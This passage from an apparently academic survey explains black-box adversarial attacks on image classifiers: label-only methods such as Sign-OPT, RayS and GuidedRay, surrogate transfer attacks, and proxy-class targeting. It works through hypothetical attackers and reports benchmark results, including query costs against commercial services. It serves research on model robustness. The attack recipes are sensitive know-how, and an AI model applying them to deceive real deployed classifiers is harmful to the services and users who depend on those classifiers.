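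### What a yes-or-no answer is worth

Sign-OPT's estimate keeps the sign of each response and discards its size. To see how much accuracy this costs, let G be the true gradient, scaled to length one, and let the q patterns be orthonormal. The estimate is

v = Σᵢ sign(uᵢ·G) · uᵢ

Its length is √q, since it is a sum of q perpendicular patterns of length one. Multiplying it by G turns every term positive, so the cosine between estimate and gradient is

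cos = Σᵢ |uᵢ·G| / √q

In a space of d dimensions, uᵢ·G behaves almost like a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The average absolute value of such a number is √(2/(πd)). There are q terms, so the expected cosine is about

q · √(2/(πd)) / √q = √(2q/(πd))

Ma and colleagues prove the exact formula, which uses gamma functions and gives practically the same result as the approximation for images of ordinary size. For q = 200 and d = 150,528, the cosine is √(400/472,898), or about 0.029. The same calculation applies to HopSkipJump's normal, because it is also a sum of signed patterns.

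With full scores, 200 patterns gave a cosine of 0.036. Discarding the size of the responses therefore lowers the cosine by about a fifth, and an attacker can make up for this by using π/2 times as many patterns (57% more). Sign-OPT sacrifices accuracy, "significantly" so according to Ma and colleagues, but the trade is a good one because Sign-OPT can test 2,000 directions with the 2,000 queries that OPT uses to test 200. This raises its cosine to 0.092.

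The gap between label attacks and score attacks is much wider than 57%, so most of it must have other causes. A label-only attacker has to find the boundary before learning anything, and find it again after every move. The attacker also starts far from the original image, whereas a score attack starts at the original and often needs to move only a short distance.

### Searching only the corners

RayS (2020) searches for a direction without estimating gradients. Like Square Attack, it suits ℓ∞ limits and moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so it considers only directions made of +1s and −1s. It starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image, and measures the distance to a wrong label in that direction. Then it reverses the signs across the whole image, in each half, in each quarter and so on, and keeps a reversal if it shortens the distance. Trying large blocks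 first helps for the same reason that tiles help score attacks.

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares several surrogate-free attacks on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier. The table shows the share of 1,000 images on which each attack succeeded within 5,000 queries. GuidedRay is the paper's own method, and Bounce is a boundary attack from 2024.

| Attack | Untargeted, ℓ∞ limit 0.03 | Targeted, ℓ∞ limit 0.2 |
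|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 19.2% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 20.1% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 93.4% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 93.9% | 40.2% |

The limit of 0.03 is slightly stricter than 8/255, so a label alone is enough for an untargeted attack with an ordinary limit. RayS had already succeeded on 67.6% of the images after 1,000 queries. But the comparison puts Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump at a disadvantage, because methods that estimate gradients are better at shrinking a change than at meeting a fixed ℓ∞ limit.

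Later attacks are designed to waste fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe one, ADBA, which reverses two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both results at the current distance. If only one gets a wrong label, ADBA keeps it without measuring its exact distance. Their own attack, DPAttack, replaces the uniform starting direction with a pattern based on the frequencies in the original image, which takes no queries. It also avoids cutting coherent regions of this pattern into arbitrary blocks, because gradient values of opposite sign within a block partly cancel out. They report that DPAttack succeeds more often than earlier label-only attacks, particularly with small query budgets, and that it also worked on biomedical images from the PathMNIST collection. This is some evidence that such attacks don't depend on everyday photographs.

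### Faster descent for small changes

Xu and colleagues also improved Sign-OPT, a ray method for ℓ2 limits, by adding momentum. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a running average of earlier moves, estimates the gradient at a point slightly ahead in that direction, and uses the result to update both the current direction and the average. They prove that, for an idealized version of the algorithm, the remaining error falls at least as fast as 1/T² after T steps, compared with ln(T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction, which nobody can guarantee for a real classifier.

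The attacks were tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against two models: Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The table gives the average ℓ2 change to a picture after 10,000 queries, so smaller numbers are better for the attacker.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
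| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 10.64 | 32.95 | 21.73 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 27.53 | 25.27 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 24.02 | 12.99 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse grid | 3.92 | 3.99 | 15.37 | 8.31 |

Momentum halved the change to the image in targeted attacks on Swin but made little difference on Inception-v4, where Sign-OPT did slightly better in the untargeted test. Drawing the patterns on a coarse grid of 56 by 56 pixels, which has 9,408 values, helped everywhere. For 200 patterns and d = 9,408, the formula gives a cosine of 0.116 times the share of the gradient's length that the grid can represent.

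Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the ℓ2 norm of the change is below √(0.001·d), which is 16.4 for Inception-v4 and 12.3 for Swin. Changing every value by 8/255 gives roughly this norm. The average untargeted attack in the table is well below the limit, while the average targeted attack is below it only with the coarse grid.

Some targets, such as CLIP, are much harder to attack. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and it can classify an image by choosing the best-fitting class name. In untargeted attacks on a large version of CLIP, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images after 10,000 queries and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. Ma and colleagues' attack, Prior-OPT, progresses faster by also using gradients from surrogate models.

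### The starting image

An untargeted attack needs no images except the one it alters, because any wrong label counts as success and almost any large enough change produces one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues list random noise, a random image and the uniform pattern of +1s as the usual starting points. In Ma and colleagues' tests, untargeted attacks could start from the best of 100 random directions.

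A targeted attack has to make the classifier return one particular class out of perhaps a thousand, and noise hardly ever does that. This is why RayS scored 0% in Yuan and colleagues' comparison, even though the limit of 0.2 allowed each pixel value to change by up to 51 on the scale from 0 to 255. In a separate test with 10,000 queries per image, RayS never found a direction that led to the target class at any distance.

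The other attacks in that comparison each received one image that the target model already placed in the target class. For HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, the line from the original image to this one is certain to reach that class. Attacks that use only +1s and −1s keep the sign of each value's change but not its size, so the resulting direction may not reach the class. Yuan and colleagues measured how often such a direction still reaches it at some distance.

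| Target's training data | Number of classes | Direction from another class's image | Direction from a target-class image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

An image of the right class nearly doubled the chances with 10 classes and multiplied them by about 19 with 1,000. The three collections also differ in image size and in the classifier tested, so the number of classes may not explain the whole trend. Still, it makes sense that an image of the right class helps more when there are more wrong classes to end up in.

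GuidedRay makes several versions of each image by rotating it, cropping it, adding noise or changing its colours. It turns each version into a direction of +1s and −1s and tests it with a single query. Once a direction reaches the target class, GuidedRay refines it in the same way as RayS. With one image, it succeeded on 40.2% of ImageNet attacks within 5,000 queries. The success rate rose to 57.9% with three images, 71.4% with ten and 77.4% with thirty. Finding a usable starting direction seems to be the main obstacle under this generous limit, since with one image and up to 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found one in only 42.0% of cases, barely more than the share of attacks that succeeded.

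Thirty images of one class are far fewer than a training set contains, and the attacker can check each with one query. Boris, whose account at the bird service returns only labels, could run an untargeted attack immediately. To make the service return a particular species, he would need at least one photograph that it already labels as that species, and he could probably find one online.

This step may be harder in practice than in the published tests. Ma and colleagues and Xu and colleagues take their starting images from the training set, and Yuan and colleagues take theirs from the same image collections they use for testing. None of them tried starting images from an unrelated source. The source may matter little for HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, since any image with the right label gives a valid start, though a poor one could lie further from the boundary and require more queries. GuidedRay's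 success rates depend more directly on the images, because the attack has to find a direction that works.

### What missing scores cost

The survey by Suya and colleagues gives the most direct comparison. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used full scores almost always succeeded. The experiments used 100 ImageNet images and, unless stated otherwise, an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The survey doesn't restate the setting for these figures, but they are probably for targeted attacks because they follow a comparison of such attacks. The 20% is therefore compatible with RayS's 93.4% success rate in untargeted attacks.

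Even untargeted attacks need more queries when they use only labels. In Yuan and colleagues' test, RayS had fooled the classifier on slightly less than half of the images after 500 queries. Square Attack, which uses full scores, needed a median of 11 queries against ResNet-50. The comparison is only rough, because the networks differ and Square Attack had a looser limit.

Some images are so easy to attack that it makes no difference whether the classifier returns scores or only a label. In Suya and colleagues' untargeted tests, Inception v3 misclassified about 35% of images as soon as Square Attack added its initial stripes. An attacker who sees only labels can send the same striped images.

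Top-k scores reveal more than a label but less than the full set of scores, and their usefulness depends on the attacker's goal. In an untargeted attack, the correct class remains the top prediction until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can see its score throughout. Most score-based attacks need only that score and work without modification. Returning only the top score instead of all scores therefore does little to stop these attacks.

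For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to top-k scores as Ilyas and colleagues had adapted NES, by starting from an image of the target class. The NES version shrinks the change whenever its objective passes a fixed threshold. That rule made Square Attack less effective, so Suya and colleagues used a threshold that starts at 1 and halves after ten unsuccessful rounds in a row.

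They then compared three targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries against a service that returned only the top class and its score. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew. But it lost to SignFlip, a label-only attack that keeps the target class in first place, over most of the query range.

This means that in 2023 nobody knew how to exploit a partial list of scores in a targeted attack, not that the score is useless. An attacker who has the score can always run SignFlip and should be able to use the score to improve on it. The label-only attacks of 2025 and 2026 have since raised the standard that a top-k attack would have to beat.

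## Transfer between models, and what shared training data adds

Ana cannot query the bird service, so she has to finish her altered picture using a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. *SoK*, a survey by Suya and colleagues, says that whether it does depends on how closely the surrogate's decision boundaries resemble the target's, and on how well her attack finds changes that also work on other models. Researchers have greatly improved the attacks. Far fewer experiments have measured how much the resemblance depends on training data, though it is known to be one factor.

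### Making the image at home

Ana has the surrogate's weights, so she can compute its exact gradient. The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Let L be the loss, a number that rises as the surrogate loses confidence in the correct class. The attack moves every pixel value by the full limit in whichever direction raises L:

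x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

An iterated attack, such as projected gradient descent, spreads the perturbation over several smaller steps. With ε = 16/255 and ten steps, each step is 1.6/255.

Multi-step attacks fool the surrogate much more often than single-step attacks do, but they often fool other models less. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports that a single-step attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. With ten steps, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The extra steps overfit to details of ResNet-50 that VGG-16 doesn't share.

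Momentum reduces this problem. The attacker keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows its sign instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇L(x) / ‖∇L(x)‖₁

The number μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Directions that recur at every step build up in the total, while those that appear once or change sign mostly cancel out. Input variation has a similar purpose. Before computing each gradient, the attacker shrinks the picture by a random amount and pads it back to full size, so the change has to work on many versions of it. The attacker can also average the losses or scores of several surrogates and follow the gradient of that average.

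The table shows how often each attack fooled ImageNet classifiers at a limit of 16/255. ViT and Swin are transformers, so they differ most from ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps, momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
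| Momentum, random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| Momentum, four surrogates | surrogate | surrogate | surrogate | 65.3% | 32.2% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

ResNet-50 is the only surrogate in every row except the one with four surrogates. MEF searches for an adversarial example whose close neighbours also fool the surrogate, and OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations. With OPS, adversarial examples made using only ResNet-50 fool a transformer nine times out of ten.

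These are error rates, so they include any pictures the target would have misclassified without an attack. The limit is also twice the usual 8/255. More importantly for Ana, every surrogate and every target is an ImageNet classifier, so the benchmark measures transfer between architectures with the data held constant.

Targeted attacks transfer less well. A plain attack run for 300 steps on four surrogates made three of them return the chosen class for about 99% of images, but it succeeded on less than 1% of images against Swin and on none against ViT. The best method in the benchmark learns a new combination of image transformations at each step. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, its success rate was 84.3% against Swin and 41.5% against ViT.

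### Alignment

A surrogate is useful if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much a difference in direction costs. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about δ·g. Under an ℓ2 limit of ε, an attacker with the target's weights would choose δ = ε·g/‖g‖ and gain ε‖g‖. Ana has to choose δ = ε·ĝ/‖ĝ‖ instead, which gains ε·(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖. Her gain as a share of the best possible gain is

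α = (ĝ·g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

The alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is the cosine of the angle between them. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.1 yields a tenth of the white-box gain. By the formula for score attacks, an attacker estimating the gradient from queries would need about 1,500 random patterns to reach the same alignment on a 224 by 224 image.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. If those signs are correct for pixel values that make up a share p of the total Σ|gᵢ|, where g is the target model's gradient, then changing those values raises the target's loss and changing the others lowers it. The attacker therefore gets p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 of the white-box gain, which is a fifth when p is 60%.

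The same geometry explains why several surrogates work better than one. Suppose that K surrogates all have alignment α with the target, and that the remaining parts of their gradients are at right angles to one another. If each gradient has length one, averaging them leaves the useful part at α and shrinks the rest to √((1 − α²)/K). The alignment of the average is

α_K = α / √(α² + (1 − α²)/K)

Four surrogates, each with an alignment of 0.1, would together reach 0.2 if their mistakes were independent. Real surrogates gain less because models trained on the same pictures share some of their mistakes.

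Demontis and colleagues identify two other influences on transfer. For a given alignment between the surrogate's gradients and the target's, a target with larger gradients is easier to fool. A surrogate is less reliable if training it on another sample from the same population would change its loss greatly, because the attack may then exploit quirks of the sample. Simpler, more strongly regularized models vary less between samples and usually make better surrogates. Experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware supported the analysis, though many of the models were far simpler than a modern image classifier. In tests on deep networks, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that a surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's correlated much more strongly with success than other properties of the surrogate did.

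The formula for α assumes that the loss changes at a steady rate, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the change to the image grows. Repeated steps also help Ana less than they help an attacker who can query the target model. That attacker's errors tend to cancel out, but a surrogate's errors can point the same way at every step and accumulate.

### Fragile features

Alignment describes when attacks transfer, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained networks should have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer across architectures and training sets to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for the cause in the data.

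They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change that the attacker may make:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

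Many features could help a network predict the label but be fragile. For example, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of koalas than of gorillas, and a tiny change to the pixels could remove or reverse it. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so a network learns fragile features along with ears and fur. Two networks trained on the same kind of data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, and a change that reverses a shared one will mislead both.

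To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They might change a picture of a dog slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labeled ones. When the wrong labels were random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of one model, it should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing.

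Some of this accuracy might come from visible features that the changes had slightly strengthened. In a stricter version, all pictures of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%, and 64.4% on a reduced version of ImageNet. It could have learned the correct classes only from the adversarial changes.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the stricter dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset. The theory had predicted this pattern, though five architectures is a small sample. The researchers also cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer and teach a new network nothing useful. Fragile features therefore remain a good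 explanation of the adversarial examples that transfer, but they cannot explain every adversarial example.

Two later papers extend this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) proposes that an attacker should push an image away from the distribution it came from, or towards that of the target class, since this should mislead any model that has learned those distributions. In all three papers, the surrogate and the target model need similar training images, but not identical ones. Ana's copy of the training set should therefore help her little more than a fresh collection of similar images would.

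### The same population or the same files

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) provided the oldest evidence on this point in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits into two random halves, then trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same layout, while B had wider layers. The researchers made the smallest changes to images that fooled one network and tested the altered images on the others. They then repeated the test with the changes amplified from a root mean square of about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

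| Made on | Tested on | Training images | Error, smallest change | Error, amplified change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | Same half | 6.3% | 96% |
| A | C | Different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | Different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | Different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | Different halves | 8.2% | 50% |

Random noise of the amplified size caused errors on less than 3% of images, about as many as no change. An attacker with none of the target's files therefore does far better than random noise. But with the amplified changes, having the same files at least doubled the error rate. Fragile features explain why the rates are so far above those for noise. They don't explain why the two halves gave such different results, since both came from the same population. That difference is probably due to the variation between samples that Demontis and colleagues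 describe. With 30,000 images each, the networks may have learned a good deal that was peculiar to their own half.

In this experiment, changing the training data reduced transfer more than changing the network's layout did, whereas Alecci and colleagues found the opposite with pictures from Bing and Google. The results may differ because networks A and B were both small and fully connected, and so resembled each other much more than two modern architectures do.

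Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied the share of common images in smaller steps. They trained each surrogate and each target on half of a public dataset. For the classes that both models were trained on, the two halves had 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their images in common. Attacks tended to be more successful when the halves shared more images on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which have 100 classes each, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. The correlation was only 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST, and it was −0.43 on CIFAR-10, where attacks tended to be less successful when the halves shared more images. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. They also varied the class lists, and that effect differed between datasets too.

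A correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how much the attacker gains. The experiment also allowed changes of up to 0.3, almost ten times 8/255, and changes that large may succeed for reasons unrelated to fragile features. The evidence therefore suggests that having identical files gives Ana some advantage, but the size of that advantage at a realistic limit is unknown.

### Scraped pictures against ImageNet models

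Most attackers are more like Chen, who collected his own pictures. The closest test of his situation is the attack by Jalwana and colleagues on ImageNet classifiers, which used surrogates trained on scraped pictures. Their attack is universal, meaning that the perturbation does not depend on the picture. A generator network produces it from random noise. Drawing new noise each time worked better than reusing one fixed pattern, probably because a fixed pattern overfits the surrogates.

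The table gives the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the drop for the same attack with surrogates that shared the targets' training data and all 1,000 classes.

| Surrogates | Scraped, 2 classes | Scraped, 14 classes | Scraped, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
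| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not tested | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not tested | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

With 24 classes, surrogates trained on scraped pictures came within 4 to 14 points of those that shared the targets' data. This gap probably overstates the value of having the same pictures. The scraped surrogates had only about 24,000 training images, a fiftieth of ImageNet's total, so some of the gap may come from the other surrogates having more images and classes. Similarly, the improvement from 2 to 24 classes could come from the added classes or from the extra pictures they brought.

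Architecture mattered at least as much as data. The targets were ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2, all closely related to networks in the surrogate groups. Adding a ResNet-34 to the first group raised the drop for 14 classes by 21 points, more than switching to the targets' own data raised it for any group with 14 or 24 classes. An attacker who guessed the wrong architectures would presumably do worse than these surrogate groups did.

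The scraped pictures also covered much the same subjects as ImageNet. The search terms were mostly ImageNet class names, and ImageNet contains all six classes used for scoring (trailer trucks, tanks, police vans, military uniforms, gorillas and koalas). ImageNet's pictures came from web image searches too, so the two collections may share some photographs, and the paper mentions no check for duplicates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an attacker can replace the target's training pictures with others of the same things. It provides little evidence about an attacker who doesn't know what things the target recognizes.

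Jalwana and colleagues do not state the perturbation limit for these tests. The only limits in the paper, 15/255 and 50/255, are for a separate experiment with blended images. They also report no control with random noise, which alone could lower accuracy if the limit was large. The comparisons between surrogates are still informative, assuming the limit stayed the same throughout, but readers cannot compare the 61-point drop with the success rates in the benchmark.

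### Are two-class models safer?

Jalwana and colleagues also reversed the experiment, using ImageNet models as surrogates to attack the models trained on scraped pictures. Accuracy fell by 31 points on average for targets with 2 classes, 38 for those with 14 and 50 for those with 25. They conclude that binary classifiers are inherently more robust and suggest using them where robustness is vital.

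However, a two-class model has less accuracy to lose. The two-class targets were right about 92% of the time before the attack, and guessing between two equally common classes gives 50%, so an attack that reduced them to guessing would lower their accuracy by 42 points. For the 25-class targets, the drop from 82% to guessing would be 78 points. The two-class models lost 73% of their advantage over guessing, the 14-class models 49% and the 25-class models 64%. This correction is rough, because an attack can also push accuracy below the level of guessing. But with it the trend disappears and the two-class models lost the largest share, so the experiment doesn't support the advice.

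### Adding the target's labels

In their last experiment, Jalwana and colleagues let the attacker query the target for labels. To get training pictures near the target's decision boundary, where labels are most informative, they blended pairs of photographs in random proportions. Training two-class surrogates on 100,000 of these blends per class, labelled by the target, improved the attack by about 3.5 points.

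A better method starts with one photograph, for example of an aircraft carrier, and changes it towards "trailer truck" by attacking an adversarially trained model. The results look more natural than those from mixing. The first change is as large as 15/255. A binary search of at most about six steps then finds two nearly identical pictures that the target labels differently. This method raised the gain to 5.1 points with a tenth as many pictures. For the group of three surrogates, increasing the number of classes from 2 to 24 had gained about four times as much without any queries.

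## Surrogates trained on other classes or other kinds of image

Jalwana and colleagues scraped images from the web that showed much the same things as ImageNet. Many attackers have images that are less like the target's training data. In Suya and colleagues' medical example, an attacker who has ImageNet can train a surrogate to recognize a thousand classes, none of which is a disease.

An untargeted attack might still work, because it only has to disturb whatever features the target model relies on. The usual targeted attack isn't possible, because the attacker would have to change the image until the surrogate gives it the desired label, and this surrogate doesn't have that label.

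### Borrowing a related class

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) found a way round this problem in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*. A classifier assigns every picture to one of its own classes, even if the picture shows something absent from its training data. A model whose only road-vehicle classes are ambulances, school buses and lorries will probably label a pickup truck as one of these. The attacker can therefore find out which of the surrogate's classes resemble the target class.

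1. Send the target model ordinary, unaltered pictures from each of the surrogate's classes.
2. Tabulate the returned labels. The entry M(i, j) is the share of pictures from surrogate class i that the target labels as j. Inkawhich and colleagues call this table the class-correspondence matrix.
3. To make the target return class t, look for the surrogate class with the highest share in column t. This is the proxy class.
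4. Use the surrogate to push the picture to be altered towards the proxy class, then submit the result to the target.

The target only has to return a label, and it receives no altered pictures until the attack itself.

Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways to push the picture. The targeted momentum iterative method (TMIM) works at the surrogate's output. It is the momentum attack from ordinary transfer, aimed at a class, and it minimizes

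−log p(proxy | x + δ)

The feature distribution attack (FDA) works on the surrogate's intermediate layers. The attacker first trains small auxiliary networks, each of which takes the output of one layer and estimates the probability that the picture belongs to the proxy class. The attack then maximizes the average of the following quantity over the chosen layers, where f_ℓ(x) is the output of layer ℓ:

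p(proxy | f_ℓ(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖₂ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖₂

The probability is higher when the features resemble the proxy class, and the second term is higher when they differ from the original picture's. Since η was at most 0.00001, the second term has little effect unless the probability has almost stopped changing.

FDA should transfer better. The surrogate's output depends on boundaries between its own classes, such as the one between pickup trucks and turtles, which are irrelevant to a target that has neither class. Intermediate layers represent features such as wheels, scales and fur, which two models with different classes may both use.

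### Results with no classes in common

To test this, Inkawhich and colleagues grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as "snake" and "large vehicle". They gave 15 to the surrogates and 15 to the targets, in two different splits. In the easier split, both sides had dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In the harder split, the surrogates had all the dogs, and the targets had all the cats and road vehicles.

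The attacks used a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as surrogates, with ten steps and a limit of 16/255. The table shows average results for six target architectures. The last column counts every wrong label, whether or not it was the desired one.

| Split | Target class | Proxy class | TMIM, targeted | FDA, targeted | FDA, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Any dog | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% | 75.4% |
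| Easier | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Easier | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| Easier | Big cat | House cat | 11.3% | 54.1% | 74.1% |
| Easier | Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% | 45.9% |
| Easier | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% | 59.9% |
| Harder | Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% | 60.8% |
| Harder | Spider | Insect | 7.0% | 44.4% | 55.7% |
| Harder | House cat | Spaniel | 5.1% | 22.5% | 59.7% |
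| Harder | Fungus | Fruit | 2.2% | 5.6% | 51.7% |

A targeted attack can therefore succeed more than half the time even if the surrogate wasn't trained on the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that the best targeted attacks between ordinary ImageNet models had a success rate of about 50% at the time. But those attacks had to hit one class out of 1,000, while these had to hit one out of 15 (or either of two, for the dogs).

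The tests also used only the pairs with the strongest correspondences in the matrix. FDA averaged 33% over the eleven pairs in the easier split and 21% over the ten in the harder split. These pairs covered only nine and seven of the 15 target classes, respectively, and an attacker who wanted one of the other classes would probably do worse. All the pictures came from ImageNet, so the surrogates and targets had different classes but shared a source and labelling methods.

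A second experiment removed that last advantage by using ImageNet models as surrogates for classifiers trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place. About ten classes appear in both collections. FDA made the target return "shoe shop" for 80.8% of pictures, using ImageNet's shoe-shop class as the proxy. With a mountain tent as the proxy, it produced "campsite" for 59.5%, but with a geyser it produced "hot spring" for only 6.6%. Across the 20 pairs tested, the average success rate was 44% for the eight classes in both collections and 26% for the other twelve. Having the target class in the surrogate's training data clearly helps, though individual pairs differed much more than these two averages did.

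FDA also caused some error on at least 75% of the pictures for every pair. Many kinds of place look alike, so it may be easy to make a classifier of places choose a similar class.

### Why a strong correspondence can fail

Boats and large vehicles had one of the strongest correspondences in the easier split, yet the attack through "boat" succeeded on only 2.1% of pictures. The matrix measures how often the target returns "large vehicle" for a real photograph of a boat, but the attack succeeds only if the target returns "large vehicle" for a picture of something else, such as a snake, after a small change towards "boat".

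Real boats may resemble large vehicles because of their shape and size. A limited change to a snake picture can't reproduce that shape and size, so it may instead add finer features that the surrogate associates with boats. The target may not associate these features with vehicles. Consistent with this explanation, the attack through "boat" changed the label of 59.9% of the pictures, but hardly ever to "large vehicle".

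Success also depends on the original picture. When Inkawhich and colleagues attacked "snake" through "lizard", they succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. No kind of picture was easiest for every pair of classes, so an attacker would have to learn which kind works best for each pair. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that the two classes must still correspond strongly, but they did not test weak pairs.

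Building the matrix also takes queries. Inkawhich and colleagues ran all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set through a Places365 classifier. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, an attacker would pay $75 for this, but only once, since the same matrix works for every picture and every target class. With his 5,000 queries, Boris could send five pictures from each ImageNet class, which would reveal a correspondence of 60% but could easily miss one of 10%.

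An attacker might not need the matrix, because most of the strong pairs were ones a person could guess, such as snake and lizard, and the pattern hardly changed between target architectures. An attacker who knows the target's class names could probably choose reasonable proxies without sending a query.

### Unrelated pictures, or very few

Untargeted attacks need no proxy class, and researchers had already used them between models with different classes. Inkawhich and colleagues cite a 2019 attack by Naseer and colleagues that uses a generator, a network that produces the perturbations. The attacker trains the generator on a large collection of pictures so that the altered versions raise the surrogate's loss. Because it has to work on the whole collection, it is less likely to depend on details of one picture. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* later used a generator too.

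These attacks use one set of pictures to train the generator and another to train the surrogate. The generator's pictures can be unrelated to the target's training data even when the surrogate is trained on the same data as the target. To show that an attack works despite a real mismatch, an experiment has to change the surrogate's data too.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020) instead reduced the amount of data. In their setting, known as a no-box attack, the attacker sends no queries and trains on a handful of pictures. But Inkawhich and colleagues note that these pictures come from the same distribution as the target's training set and therefore have the same classes. On Suya and colleagues' scales, this attacker has little data but complete overlap.

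In *MF-CLIP*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) also use "no-box" for an attacker who has no access to the target's training data and no knowledge of its distribution. The term can therefore describe an attacker with a small sample of the right kind of data or with none. Their attacker makes up for the missing data by downloading a model already trained on a vast number of images.

### CLIP as a surrogate

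CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, can classify images into almost any list of named classes. This seems to solve the problem of unknown classes, since the attacker only has to list their names.

However, Zhang and colleagues found that unmodified CLIP made a poor surrogate. They explain this by its margins. If h(x, y) is the similarity that CLIP computes between picture x and class name y, the margin over another class y′ is

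Δ = h(x, y) − h(x, y′)

CLIP's features for images of 37 cat and dog breeds formed two clear groups, one for cats and one for dogs, but the breeds within each group lay close together. An attack can therefore make CLIP misclassify one breed as another with a change that has little effect on a model trained to tell the breeds apart.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to widen the margins and then trained a generator against it. In untargeted tests on seven datasets, their attack beat the best earlier one by an average of 15.23%. They made sure that none of the fine-tuning images were in the target's training set, but the images could still have been a fresh sample from the same population, which counts as complete overlap.

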